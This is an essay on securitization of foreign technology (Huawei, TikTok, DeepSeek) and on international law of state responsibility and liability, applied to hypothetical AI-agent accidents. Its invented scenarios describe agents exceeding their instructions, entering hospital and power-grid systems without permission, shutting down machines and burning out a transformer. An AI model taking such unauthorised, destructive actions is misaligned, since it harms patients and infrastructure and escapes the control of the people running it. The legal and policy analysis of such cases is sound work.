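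In everyday security practices, speakers link the large danger to small ones that people already know, such as online fraud. They also ask people to help and warn that careless users endanger everyone. Technification means presenting an issue as a technical matter for experts, which makes a political choice look neutral. AI incidents seem especially open to technification because only a few people can make sense of billions of agent runs. A minister who says "our experts have traced it to B" will therefore face few informed questions.

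### Huawei, TikTok and DeepSeek

Governments restricted several Chinese products before those products had caused any major incident. China has made similar claims about American technology.

| Product and country | Who spoke | To whom | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei network equipment, United States | A House committee in 2012, President Trump in 2019 | Phone companies, Congress, allies | A ban on federal purchases, then a declared emergency and export restrictions |
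| Huawei network equipment, Britain | Ministers and the cyber security agency in 2020 | Parliament and phone companies | No new 5G equipment after 2020, and removal by the end of 2027 |
| TikTok, United States | Trump in 2020, officials and legislators of both parties in 2024 | Courts, then Congress | Judges blocked the first ban; a 2024 law required a sale or a ban |
| DeepSeek's AI services, Australia | The home affairs minister and department in 2025 | Government bodies | Removal from government devices |
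| Nvidia's AI chips, China | The internet regulator in 2025 | Chinese technology companies | Pressure not to buy them |

The case against Huawei was mainly about what China might do in future. The public part of the 2012 House report contained no proof that the company had spied through its equipment. In 2019, British inspectors found serious flaws in Huawei's software, but Britain's cyber security agency did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. In January 2020, the British government allowed Huawei a limited role in 5G networks. It reversed that decision in July, after new American restrictions on Huawei's chip supply made it harder for the agency to vouch for the company's products. Critics in Parliament had also been pressing for a ban.

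In May 2019, Trump called Huawei very dangerous but said in the same remarks that it might become part of a trade deal. He presumably would not have considered bargaining over the company for better trade terms if he had seen it as a threat to national survival.

TikTok's history shows how much the audience matters. In 2020 judges ruled that Trump's emergency powers did not cover a ban. In 2024, after classified briefings, large majorities in Congress passed a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025. Meanwhile, Pew Research Center surveys found that public support for a ban had fallen from half of Americans in March 2023 to about a third by the summer of 2024. Trump, back in office and now popular on the app, repeatedly postponed enforcement until a group led by American investors took over most of the US business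 in January 2026.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a conceptual paper on AI and geopolitics, offers a possible reason why Huawei had fewer defenders than TikTok. People with direct experience of a technology may be less swayed by abstract stories about the threat it poses. About 170 million Americans used TikTok, but hardly anyone feels a personal connection to a mobile phone mast. If this is right, it may be harder to turn the public against a foreign AI assistant that people use every day than against one they have never seen.

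Soon after the Chinese AI company DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, researchers found that it had left a database with users' chats open to anyone on the internet, apparently through carelessness. On 4 February, Australia ordered government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, citing national security. The minister, Tony Burke, said the approach didn't depend on the country of origin.

Italy's data protection authority had blocked the app five days earlier on privacy grounds, because DeepSeek had not given satisfactory answers about personal data. The same authority had blocked OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023, then let it return within about a month, after OpenAI made changes. South Korea used both approaches in 2025. Several ministries blocked DeepSeek on their own computers, while the privacy regulator suspended new downloads and allowed them again in April. A company can satisfy a privacy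 regulator by changing its conduct, but it can do little about the objection that its home government might one day give it orders.

The bans on DeepSeek are weak examples of securitization by the test in the 1998 book, because an employer that chooses software for its own staff doesn't break any normal rule. Forcing the sale of an app that half the country uses comes much closer to meeting the test, and so would some American proposals to ban Chinese open-weight models.

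In China, regulators reportedly told large technology companies in early 2023 not to offer access to ChatGPT, and the state newspaper China Daily warned that it could help the US government spread disinformation. In July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American chip company, to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 AI chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but the worry had some basis because US legislators had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so commercial motives are as hard to rule out there as in the US.

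### When the threat is to humanity

In all of these cases the speaker wanted to protect one country. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, introduced the term macrosecuritization for claims that something larger is under threat, such as a civilisation or, most relevantly here, humanity. Officials outside the West also make such claims. *Chinese Macrosecuritization* traces how Chinese officials have spoken about global dangers, including nuclear weapons and the climate.

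The political scientist Nathan Sears wrote a dissertation on why great powers so often fail to act on threats to humanity. According to the abstract in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, whenever such a threat appears, the view that humanity is in danger and the powers must restrain themselves together competes with the view that the nation is in danger and must get ahead of its rivals. The powers usually fail to act when they fear their rivals more than the shared danger. Sears expected that whether the national view prevails would depend on how stable the balance of power is, how strong that view's domestic supporters are, and what leaders believe about the threat.

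The dissertation's main cases are the control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. After the Second World War, scientists and some officials wanted international control of atomic energy, but the United States and the Soviet Union ended up in an arms race. *Against Aschenbrenner* lists ten cases that Sears considered and counts the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons as at least partial successes. The success on biological weapons was very partial, since the Soviet Union joined the ban and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme.

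Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) take a stricter view in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, concluding that no attempt to have nuclear weapons or climate change treated as a security threat to all humanity has succeeded. They link these failures to the way such claims portray humanity's time as finite. The disagreement about nuclear weapons seems to be partly about how to define success. Nine countries still have the bomb, but agreements that slow its spread count as progress if success is a matter of degree.

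Sears also makes success depend on results. In the definition that *Against Aschenbrenner* quotes, an attempt fails if states do not respond well enough to "reduce or neutralize the danger". That makes sense if the concern is survival, but governments might fully accept a claim, choose the wrong remedy and still count as unpersuaded.

A critic could add that incentives matter more than stories. In *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay that *Against Aschenbrenner* criticises, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a treaty on superintelligence would be unstable because either side could gain a decisive lead by breaking out of it. If he is right, leaders who sincerely fear for humanity might still race. The reply is that talk of a race can create one, because each side takes the other's preparations as proof that it is racing. Both effects are plausible, and it is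 hard to tell them apart in Sears's cases.

Speaking for humanity can also serve a particular country's interests. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether the security policy that Sears proposed would safeguard humanity or spread existing power around the globe. If country B's allies run the inspectorate, country A will be less likely to believe that a demand for inspections in every country is for everyone's sake.

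### One accident, two speeches

Suppose investigators confirm that the agent in A's nine hospitals belonged to a company in B and was meant only to collect prices. It got in through a software flaw and shut down machines it mistook for obstacles. Nobody in B's government knew about it. A's president could describe the accident in two ways.

| | "They endangered us" | "This endangers everyone" |
|---|---|---|
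| Who is threatened | A's patients and A's sovereignty | Hospitals in every country |
| Source of the danger | B and its companies | Agents that exceed their instructions |
| Measures this week | Block B's AI services, disable the company's servers, recall the ambassador | Warn other countries, share the flaw and the logs, pause similar agents everywhere |
| Measures this year | Sanctions, a ban on B's models, export controls | Compulsory incident reports, containment standards, joint inspections |
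| Who must change | B | Everyone, including A's own companies |

Both speeches could justify breaking normal rules. Pausing agents everywhere would interrupt a lot of lawful business, and inspections would limit A's sovereignty as well as B's. A speaker could instead treat the accident as an ordinary risk and propose a software fix, a fine and better testing.

In a hypothetical example, A's hospitals suffer 20 such accidents a year. Agents from A's own companies cause 10, agents from B's cause 4 and agents from elsewhere cause 6. A perfect ban on B's agents prevents 4 accidents. Containment standards that halve everyone's accidents prevent 10 if all countries adopt them, 8 if B refuses, and 5 if only A adopts them. A would therefore prevent more accidents by regulating only its own companies than by banning B's agents.

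Wæver repeats a warning by other scholars that security language encourages people to think in terms of "us" and "them", and so to overlook their own part in a problem. In this example, the speech about B leaves out 16 of the 20 accidents, including the 10 caused by agents from A's own companies. The speech could also make A's companies less careful. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American AI companies used national security language when the US government asked for advice on its AI plans. If leadership in AI is a matter of national security, any rule that slows the companies looks like help for the rival.

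If B had attacked deliberately, A would need better defences and perhaps a credible threat of retaliation. Containment standards wouldn't restrain an attacker who ignores them, and a ban might not either, since the attacker could rent servers in a third country. A president who gives a speech before investigators have determined B's intent may therefore choose measures that fit the wrong problem.

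A president could also combine the two speeches, as the G7 leaders did in their statement on Chernobyl.

### Measuring the language of AI policy

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for both kinds of speech in 25 American texts about AI, from government bodies, scientific groups and the press. They labelled passages with 30 codes and counted how often the codes appeared together. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" once. "Militarization" appeared with "risk" 27 times and with "adversary" 18 times. In these texts, adversaries tend to come up in discussions of military matters and hardly ever in discussions of regulation.

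Descriptions of AI also varied with the speaker's job. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used the language of risk, while scientific groups more often described AI as a danger to all of humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that managing risks allows more lasting cooperation than naming threats. This may well be true, but they counted words in one country's texts and didn't measure cooperation, so their study can't establish it.

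In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official texts on AI from the EU, the United States and China, dated from 2023 to 2025. They recorded which terms appeared within 15 words of each other, then scored each pair. A score of 0 means two terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always appear together. For example, two terms that each appear in 10% of passages would appear together in 1% of passages by chance. If they actually appear together in 4%, the score is 0.43.

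In the EU's texts, the closest neighbour of "safety" was "health", with a score of 0.52. In the American texts it was "robustness", at 0.38. The closest neighbour of the Chinese word *anquan* was "stability", at 0.24. *Anquan* means both safety and security, which could cause trouble after an incident. If a Chinese official complains of an *anquan* problem with an American model, a translator has to decide whether the official means a malfunction or a threat to the state.

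Guo and Zhang infer that the three governments use similar words but are regulating fundamentally different things. The scores alone don't establish that. The EU's AI Act is a product safety law, so it puts "safety" near "health", but a speech by an EU defence minister might not. Neither study covers the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026, which may have changed how officials talk.

### Speech, routine and real threats

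Securitization theory describes cases better than it predicts them. If a government adopts exceptional measures, a scholar can conclude that its audience accepted the claim of a security threat, and then cite that acceptance to explain the measures. To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers would have to record the claims made in the first days after many incidents and predict which ones would succeed before checking what governments did.

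Researchers would also need to decide whose acceptance counts. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* quotes the complaint that, without clear criteria for the audience, they can't easily tell which of several explanations is best. For TikTok, the audience could be the courts, Congress, the public or Trump. Stritzel asks what acceptance means under a dictator, where people may keep quiet out of fear. China's internet regulator probably did not need to persuade anyone that Nvidia's chips were dangerous to get companies to do what it wanted.

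Other critics doubt that speeches are the main way issues become security threats. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security* (2008), objects to the focus on powerful speakers and the moment when they intervene. Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans study the daily work of police, border guards and other security professionals. Croft, in *European non-traditional security theory*, treats their approach as a rival school. Thierry Balzacq stresses the audience's circumstances and, in later work, the practices and tools of government.

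Australia's ban on DeepSeek fits their view rather well. In April 2023, the government used a standing security policy to order TikTok off official devices. When DeepSeek became popular, officials issued the same kind of order, about two weeks after the release of its best-known model. No politician had to convince the nation that its survival was threatened. After an AI incident, a government may likewise use whichever list, form or sanctions power it already has, much as governments did after Chernobyl and NotPetya.

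The theory also leaves open whether a threat is real. Wæver asks what people do by calling something a security problem, and a false claim can work as well as a true one. But a government has to know whether a threat is real. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, admitted in 2022 that employees had improperly obtained data about American journalists, so the worry about its access to data had some basis. In 2024, US officials revealed that hackers working for China had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. The hackers got in partly through known flaws in American-made equipment, which the ban on Huawei did not address.

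## When a state must answer for harm caused by private technology

A government can ban a foreign company's products, or accuse the country they come from, without proving anything to a judge. It needs a legal argument to claim compensation or to respond in a way that would normally be unlawful, such as disabling servers in the other country. When a private company did the damage, the injured state can argue that the company was acting for its government, that the government failed to take reasonable care, or that a treaty requires payment whoever was at fault.

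### When private conduct counts as the state's

The usual guide to the first argument is the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a group of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly. Courts and governments treat most of the articles as an accurate statement of customary law, the binding rules that come from what states do and accept as law, although the articles aren't a treaty. A state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. It must then stop and make full reparation.

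The conduct of private people and companies is not normally attributable to the state. The International Law Commission explains that a state could in theory answer for all its nationals, but the law limits responsibility to the state as an organisation and respects the autonomy of people who act for themselves. The commission cites the 1923 murder of Enrico Tellini, an Italian general who was marking out the border between Greece and Albania. Jurists appointed by the League of Nations concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime on its territory only if it failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it or to catch the killers. By the time they answered, Italy had bombarded and occupied Corfu, and Greece had paid it 50 million lire.

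The articles contain several exceptions, four of which matter most for technology companies.

| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | What it could mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | State organs, such as ministries, armies and local councils | A military unit runs the agent |
| 5 | Bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they use it | A company screens travellers at the border on the state's behalf |
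| 8 | People acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | An intelligence service tells a company to enter a foreign network |
| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own | A government takes over an intrusion that a company began |

Article 11 requires a state to adopt private conduct as its own, not just praise it. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, announced that the occupation would continue until the United States gave in to Iran's demands. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court in The Hague, held that Iran had turned the occupation into an act of the state by approving it and deciding to keep the hostages. A president who only called a company's intrusion clever would probably not have adopted it as an act of the state.

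An official's disobedience does much less to relieve a state of responsibility than a private contractor's. Two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, then took him to their barracks and shot him. An arbitration held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their position to commit the murder. But a state that gives a private company lawful instructions generally isn't responsible if the company carries them out unlawfully. So if an AI agent exceeds its instructions, B's government is much more likely to be held responsible when its army runs the agent than when a contractor does.

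State ownership isn't enough to make a state responsible for a company's actions either. The law treats a company as separate from its shareholders, including governments, unless the company exercises public powers or the state uses its control to bring about the particular act. People who regard every large Chinese company as an arm of the Chinese government would still have to prove what the government did in the case at hand, even if they are right about its political influence.

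### The effective control test

In 1986 the ICJ ruled for the first time on how much control over a private group makes a state responsible for the group's acts. The case concerned the contras, rebels whom the United States financed, trained and armed against the government of Nicaragua. The court held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras but not for their crimes in general. To make it responsible for those crimes, Nicaragua would have had to prove that Washington had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed them.

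The court applied the same test to genocide. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica, and Bosnia argued that Serbia was responsible. Serbia's government had supported these forces and paid some of their officers. In its 2007 judgment, the ICJ required proof that Serbia had given instructions or exercised effective control for each operation, and found none for the massacre. The Bosnian Serb army would also have been equivalent to an organ of the Serbian state if it had depended on Serbia so completely that it was merely its instrument, but the court found that the army had real autonomy.

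The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented. He preferred the looser test of "overall control", which the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had used in 1999, at least where a state and an armed group share an ethnicity and a criminal purpose. He also thought the court should have demanded the papers of Serbia's defence council, since governments often hide their intentions. His objection is serious because the strict test, while protecting a state from answering for everything its clients do, also helps a government that gives its orders orally. Under that test, subsidies, a military contract and regular meetings with officials would not be enough to attribute an AI company's intrusion to a state without evidence about that particular intrusion.

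### Why countermeasures depend on attribution

If state A's military broke into a data centre in state B and deleted a company's agent, many governments would say that A had violated B's sovereignty. A could defend this as a countermeasure only if B itself had committed a wrongful act against A. If the company acted alone and B broke no duty of its own, A could not use this defence, however much damage the agent did.

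Even against a guilty state, countermeasures may be used only to make it stop or pay compensation, not to punish it. They must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible, and they may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. The injured state should first ask the other to comply and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. A government that takes countermeasures after getting the facts wrong may itself owe reparation.

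Many hostile responses need no such justification because they are lawful anyway. A can recall its ambassador, expel diplomats, or stop buying B's software if no trade agreement forbids it. Political attribution can therefore hurt a rival badly without any legal finding. The legal question matters when A wants to go further, for example by hacking B's servers or suspending a treaty obligation.

A might also plead necessity, which doesn't require a wrongful act by B. A would have to show that hacking the servers was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and that the hack did not seriously harm an essential interest of B's. A might meet this test if the agent was still shutting down hospitals, but would not if it had stopped the week before. A might still have to compensate B for damage to innocent companies' data.

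### How much evidence an accuser needs

Governments disagree about how certain they must be before they act. The US holds that the law of state responsibility sets no burden or standard of proof outside the courtroom, so a state "acts as its own judge of the facts", as quoted in EU Cyber Direct's *Charting of National Attribution Policies*. China insists on "genuine, reliable and adequate proof". In 2015 a UN group of experts that included both countries agreed that states should substantiate accusations of wrongful acts, but didn't agree on what that requires.

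The American view is compatible with the rule that a mistaken state acts at its own risk, since a government can decide for itself and answer for any error afterwards. But it seldom has to answer, because the ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

In *The Law & Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, the legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr proposes requiring accusers to back public accusations with evidence that others can check. Evidence would meet the standard if it let security companies, researchers and other governments test the claim, so the standard doesn't prescribe a particular kind of document or a percentage of certainty. It would also give lawyers a clearer record of what states do in cyberspace, which they need if customary rules are to develop. Eichensehr criticises the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands for blocking such standards.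 She would welcome an international attribution body, but only alongside the existing mix of public and private investigators, because several independent accusers are more persuasive than one.

Governments reasonably object that publishing evidence can reveal how they obtained it. If A learned about an operation by reading the emails of B's generals, it may lose that access by publishing the proof. The duty might also push governments towards private accusations, which it would not cover. AI incidents may be somewhat easier because much of the evidence belongs to companies and victims, and a company can often publish an agent's logs without exposing a spy. But the logs may also contain customers' data or enough detail to repeat the attack, so other investigators might have to examine them in confidence.

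### The duty to take reasonable care

A state can be responsible for failing to take reasonable care to prevent harm, even when it isn't responsible for the conduct of the company that caused it. Lawyers call this duty of care due diligence, and the early cases involved cross-border smoke and naval mines.

From the 1920s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) explains that the arbitrators found almost no international precedents, so they borrowed mainly from US Supreme Court cases between American states. In 1941 they decided that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. Canada had to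 pay, and the smelter had to limit its emissions. But Canada had agreed in advance to pay whatever the arbitrators awarded, and they did not examine how careful Canada had been. The case therefore supports a duty to prevent harm but gives little guidance on what counts as reasonable care.

The International Court of Justice considered how to prove a state's knowledge in the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The court never established who had laid the mines. In 1949 it held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, finding that Albania watched the coast so closely that it must have known about the mines. Albania's control of the territory was not enough to prove this knowledge. But because that control also kept Britain from gathering direct evidence, the court allowed Britain to rely more on circumstantial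 evidence. A state that cannot see the logs in a rival's data centres could argue for the same allowance.

Britain had also swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, partly to collect evidence, and the court held that this violated Albanian sovereignty. A government that hacked into B's servers to find out whose agent had attacked it might therefore break the law, even if the evidence proved its case against B.

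According to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), the Corfu judgment implies two conditions: the state knew of the potential harm, and reasonable action could have prevented or reduced it. A court can infer that a state knew. In the Srebrenica case, the ICJ found that Belgrade "could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk" of genocide. The court held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide because it had great influence over the Bosnian Serbs and did nothing, even though the genocide was not attributable to Serbia.

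That duty comes from the Genocide Convention, but the court has used the same reasoning elsewhere. A state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent harm, even though it doesn't have to succeed. In the Pulp Mills case (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on a river that forms part of their border. The court held that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them and supervise private operators. It found that Uruguay had failed to inform and negotiate with Argentina as a treaty required. But only one mill had been built, by a Finnish company, and Argentina had not proved that it was causing unlawful pollution. Argentina received no compensation.

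In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ said that due diligence in preventing serious environmental harm requires states to take appropriate measures based on science and international standards, assess risks, and notify and consult other states where appropriate. States with greater capabilities must do more. According to Slaughter and May's *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States' climate-related obligations*, a state's failure to regulate private emitters can itself be a wrongful act. All 15 judges agreed on the opinion, which is influential but not binding.

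By analogy, a country with large AI companies might have to require safety tests, check that companies carry them out, and tell its neighbours about dangerous failures. But the court set a strict standard for the climate partly because the scientific evidence of danger is conclusive, and regulators know far less about how an AI agent will fail. A power cut also may not count as environmental harm. The International Law Commission's separate draft articles on preventing transboundary harm cover risks from an activity's "physical consequences", and lawyers could dispute whether a software command that destroys a transformer qualifies.

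### Does the duty bind in cyberspace?

Governments have not agreed that due diligence is legally binding in cyberspace. The 2015 UN expert group adopted a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful acts by computer. France, the Netherlands and Japan, among others, consider due diligence a legal obligation. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have doubted that a specific rule exists. Britain argues that states' descriptions of the norm as non-binding suggest they haven't accepted it as law.

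Supporters reply that Corfu Channel set a general rule, and that states shouldn't need to renegotiate it for every new technology. Sceptics answer that a state can't monitor every packet of data crossing its territory the way it can watch a narrow strait. The supporters have the better argument about principle, since the duty has only required reasonable steps. But a customary rule needs states to accept it, and several important ones have not.

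An expert group partly addressed the sceptics' worry in 2021. It considered that a state has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of the activity or has received notice of it in good faith, and it did not expect states to monitor everything on their networks. Völkerrechtsblog's *Rethinking the Territorial Tort Exception in the Age of Proxy States* argues that the knowledge requirement still leaves a gap, because cyberattacks are hard to trace and victims can rarely prove what a government knew. Notice narrows that gap for continuing harm, because once A has sent B the server's address and the customer's name, B can no longer say that it didn't know. A can do this privately, without accusing B of anything.

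The voluntary norm fits accidents poorly because it is about "internationally wrongful acts", and a private company that makes a mistake has usually not committed one, since most international obligations bind states. The older wording from Corfu Channel, "acts contrary to the rights of other States", fits better, but lawyers could still disagree about whether it covers an accident. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written by staff of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, says that states arguably owe a duty of care that covers malfunctions as well as misuse. It concedes that responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, while agents can do things that nobody predicted.

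Whether a harm was foreseeable may depend on how specifically one describes the risk. Perhaps nobody foresaw that an agent used to compare prices would disable a hospital. But after the intrusions of summer 2026, a government could hardly claim that it had no reason to expect a capable agent with weak safeguards to enter a network without permission. The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025. Its special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, published a first report in April 2026 and may eventually consider cyberspace, though the commission's projects often take many years.

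### Cosmos 954

A state is not normally responsible for private conduct, but states have agreed to much stricter rules for a few dangerous technologies. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state is responsible for its national activities in space whether a government agency or a private company carries them out, and it must authorise and supervise the company. The article was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to leave room for business.

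Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, which means it must pay even if the victim can't prove negligence. "Launching state" includes the state that arranged the launch and the state whose territory or facility was used, and each can owe the full amount. In orbit, where both sides have chosen to take risks, the victim has to prove fault.

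Canada has made the only well-known claim under the convention. The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954, a satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, on 18 September 1977. It soon began to behave abnormally, and on 24 January 1978 it broke up over north-western Canada. The Soviet government had given Canada no warning. Later that day, the Soviet ambassador said some parts might have come down near the Aleutian Islands and any contamination should be slight and local, and he offered to send specialists. Canada declined and asked for information about the reactor, but received no written answers until March.

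Canadian and American teams searched until October. They found debris in the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan, and all but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some lethally. The search cost Canada nearly C$14 million. On 23 January 1979, a day before the convention's one-year deadline, Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, according to the documents in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). It left out costs it would have had anyway, such as regular salaries, and about US$3 million of American help.

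Canada argued that the Soviet Union was absolutely liable under the convention, and that the satellite had also violated Canada's sovereignty by entering its territory. Schwartz and Berlin considered a claim for trespass without damage extremely weak. The claim under the convention was stronger but not certain to succeed, because the convention covers death, injury and damage to property, and it was debatable whether that included the cost of searching a nearly empty wilderness.

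Negotiators met three times in 1980, when relations were very poor. The Soviet Union had just invaded Afghanistan, and Canada boycotted the Moscow Olympics. Yet on 2 April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half of the claim and a fifth of what Canada had spent, in "full and final settlement of all matters connected with the disintegration" of the satellite. The agreement mentions neither liability nor the convention, so the Soviet Union could pay without admitting that it owed anything.

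Several things made this easier than an AI case would be. Soviet officials admitted that the debris was theirs, one piece had Cyrillic writing on it, and both sides assumed throughout that the crash was an accident. The sum was also tiny for a superpower. But a rule that made fault irrelevant probably helped too, because Canada didn't have to accuse Soviet engineers of incompetence to get its money. Schwartz and Berlin repeat a newspaper account of a 1960 case, when there was no such rule, in which debris from an American rocket killed a Cuban cow. Fidel Castro called it Yankee aggression, and students marched to the US embassy with cattle to demand compensation.

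### Channelling liability to the nuclear operator

The nuclear treaties hold a company liable instead of a state. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable without proof of fault. Victims can't sue the firm that designed or supplied the reactor, even if a bad design caused the accident. In return, the operator's liability may be capped. The operator must also carry insurance or other financial security. Normally only the courts of the country where the accident happened can hear the claims.

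This arrangement spares victims the kind of argument that followed Chernobyl over whether the crew or the designers were to blame. But intent can still matter, because operators are exempt if an armed conflict caused the accident. Attribution therefore becomes important again if someone bombs a plant or perhaps sabotages its computers during a war.

Governments accepted these rules largely because they wanted the industries to grow. Suppliers were afraid to sell reactors if one accident could ruin them, insurers wanted a limit on their payouts, and the public wanted some assurance of compensation. Almost every space launch in 1972 was a government project, and the technology was secret, so someone harmed in another country could never have proved negligence. The superpowers launched most of the satellites, but debris could also fall on their own territory. It probably helped that serious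 accidents seemed unlikely and few countries would have to pay.

States have seldom used the rules, partly because few accidents have had foreign victims. When the American space station Skylab fell on Australia in 1979, a NASA lawyer had already promised that the United States would pay, but nobody reported any harm and Australia made no claim. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite and a working American one collided in orbit. A claimant would have had to prove fault, and neither government made a public claim. The procedure is also weak, since a claims commission's decision under the space convention binds the parties only if they have agreed to be bound.

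Another problem is that states may stay out of the nuclear conventions. The Soviet Union had joined neither before Chernobyl. Fukushima shows that channelling liability to the operator can work well inside a country. Japanese law makes the operator liable, and the company has paid more than ten trillion yen, but nearly all the victims were in Japan.

### One blackout by every route

Suppose a private company in state B sells an AI agent that buys electricity for factories. On Tuesday the agent, looking for lower prices, finds a password that state A's grid operator has carelessly left online. It enters the control system and changes the settings on a power line, which burns out a transformer and does $150 million of damage. On Wednesday A's government sends B's government the server addresses and the customer's account number. Nobody in B's government knew about the agent before then. B's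 officials could order the hosting company to close the account within an hour, but they don't answer the message. On Thursday the agent tries again and does another $350 million of damage.

A will probably fail if it argues that the intrusion was B's own act. The company isn't a state organ, it wasn't exercising public powers, and nobody in government told it to enter A's grid. A contract in which B's energy ministry ordered the company to enter the grid could change the result, but a contract to find cheap electricity would not. Even if the intrusion counted as B's act, A would have to identify an obligation that it breached, and states dispute how far sovereignty protects foreign computers from unintended harm.

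Under due diligence, A's claim depends on the date of the harm. B did not know about the danger on Tuesday, so A would recover nothing for that day unless it could show that B had earlier warnings, such as an inspector's report that the agent kept breaking into networks. For Thursday, A has a good claim if the duty applies to accidents in cyberspace, because B had notice and had the legal power and time to act, but did nothing.

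A must still prove causation. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) separates the factual question, whether the harm would have happened but for the conduct, from the legal one, whether the connection was direct and foreseeable enough. Bosnia failed on the factual question and received no compensation because the ICJ couldn't be sure that Serbia would have prevented the massacre had it tried. The effect of a software shutdown may be much easier to assess. If A can show from the hosting company's records that closing the account would have stopped the agent, it can claim up to $350 million. If the agent had already copied itself to servers in other countries, A might win only a declaration that B had broken its duty.

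A's operator also left the password online, and an injured party's negligence can reduce its compensation. If a tribunal attributed a fifth of the damage to that negligence, Thursday's $350 million would fall to $280 million.

| Route | Who pays | Tuesday's $150m | Thursday's $350m | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company acted for B | B | Fails | Fails | Instructions to enter the grid |
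| B failed to take care | B | Fails without earlier warnings | Up to $350m, if the duty binds | The notice, B's powers, how fast a shutdown works |
| Lawsuit in A's courts | The company | Depends on A's law | Depends on A's law | Logs, negligence, the company's assets |
| Invented treaty on the space model | B | $150m | $350m | Origin and amount of damage |
| Invented treaty on the nuclear model, with a $300m ceiling | The operator or its insurer | $300m for both days together | | Who ran the agent |

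AI agents are not legal persons and cannot owe damages, according to Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*, so the victims have to sue the company. A's courts might well order the company to pay, but if it has only $40 million and keeps that money in B, the victims will recover little. State immunity would also be an obstacle to suing B itself in A's courts. Some countries make an exception for injury or property damage on their own territory, but the victims would still have to show that B was responsible for the wrong.

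The same facts affect whether A may take countermeasures against B. On Tuesday night, B had committed no wrongful act that would justify them, though A might have pleaded necessity if the agent was about to strike again. By Thursday, A could argue that B's own inaction was wrongful and that B must order a shutdown. The outcome of the dispute about due diligence in cyberspace therefore affects when a state may hack back after a private company's accident.

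### Proposals for AI, and their problems

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that researchers on responsible AI have concentrated on preventing harm and given too little attention to compensation, especially when harm crosses borders. Legislators haven't filled that gap. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

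A space-style treaty would help victims most, but it is hard to say which state would be the equivalent of the launching state. Satellite launches are rare, visible and usually registered, whereas millions of people can start an AI agent, and its developer, modifier and operator may be in three countries. Making the developer's state pay for everything would discourage it from letting companies share models, while making the operator's state pay could leave a poor country liable for a rich country's defective product. A state that had to pay for companies' accidents might supervise them better, or the companies might become careless because the state would pay.

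The nuclear model avoids some of this by deciding in advance which company is liable. For an AI agent, the obvious candidate is the operator, which decides where the agent runs and what it may do. But that operator may be a student with a laptop, without the licence, fixed site and insurance that a nuclear operator has. Exempting developers from liability could also remove a reason for them to make safer models. Compulsory insurance for companies that run powerful agents in critical industries would be more manageable, but it would not cover agents that break into those industries from outside, as in the blackout example.

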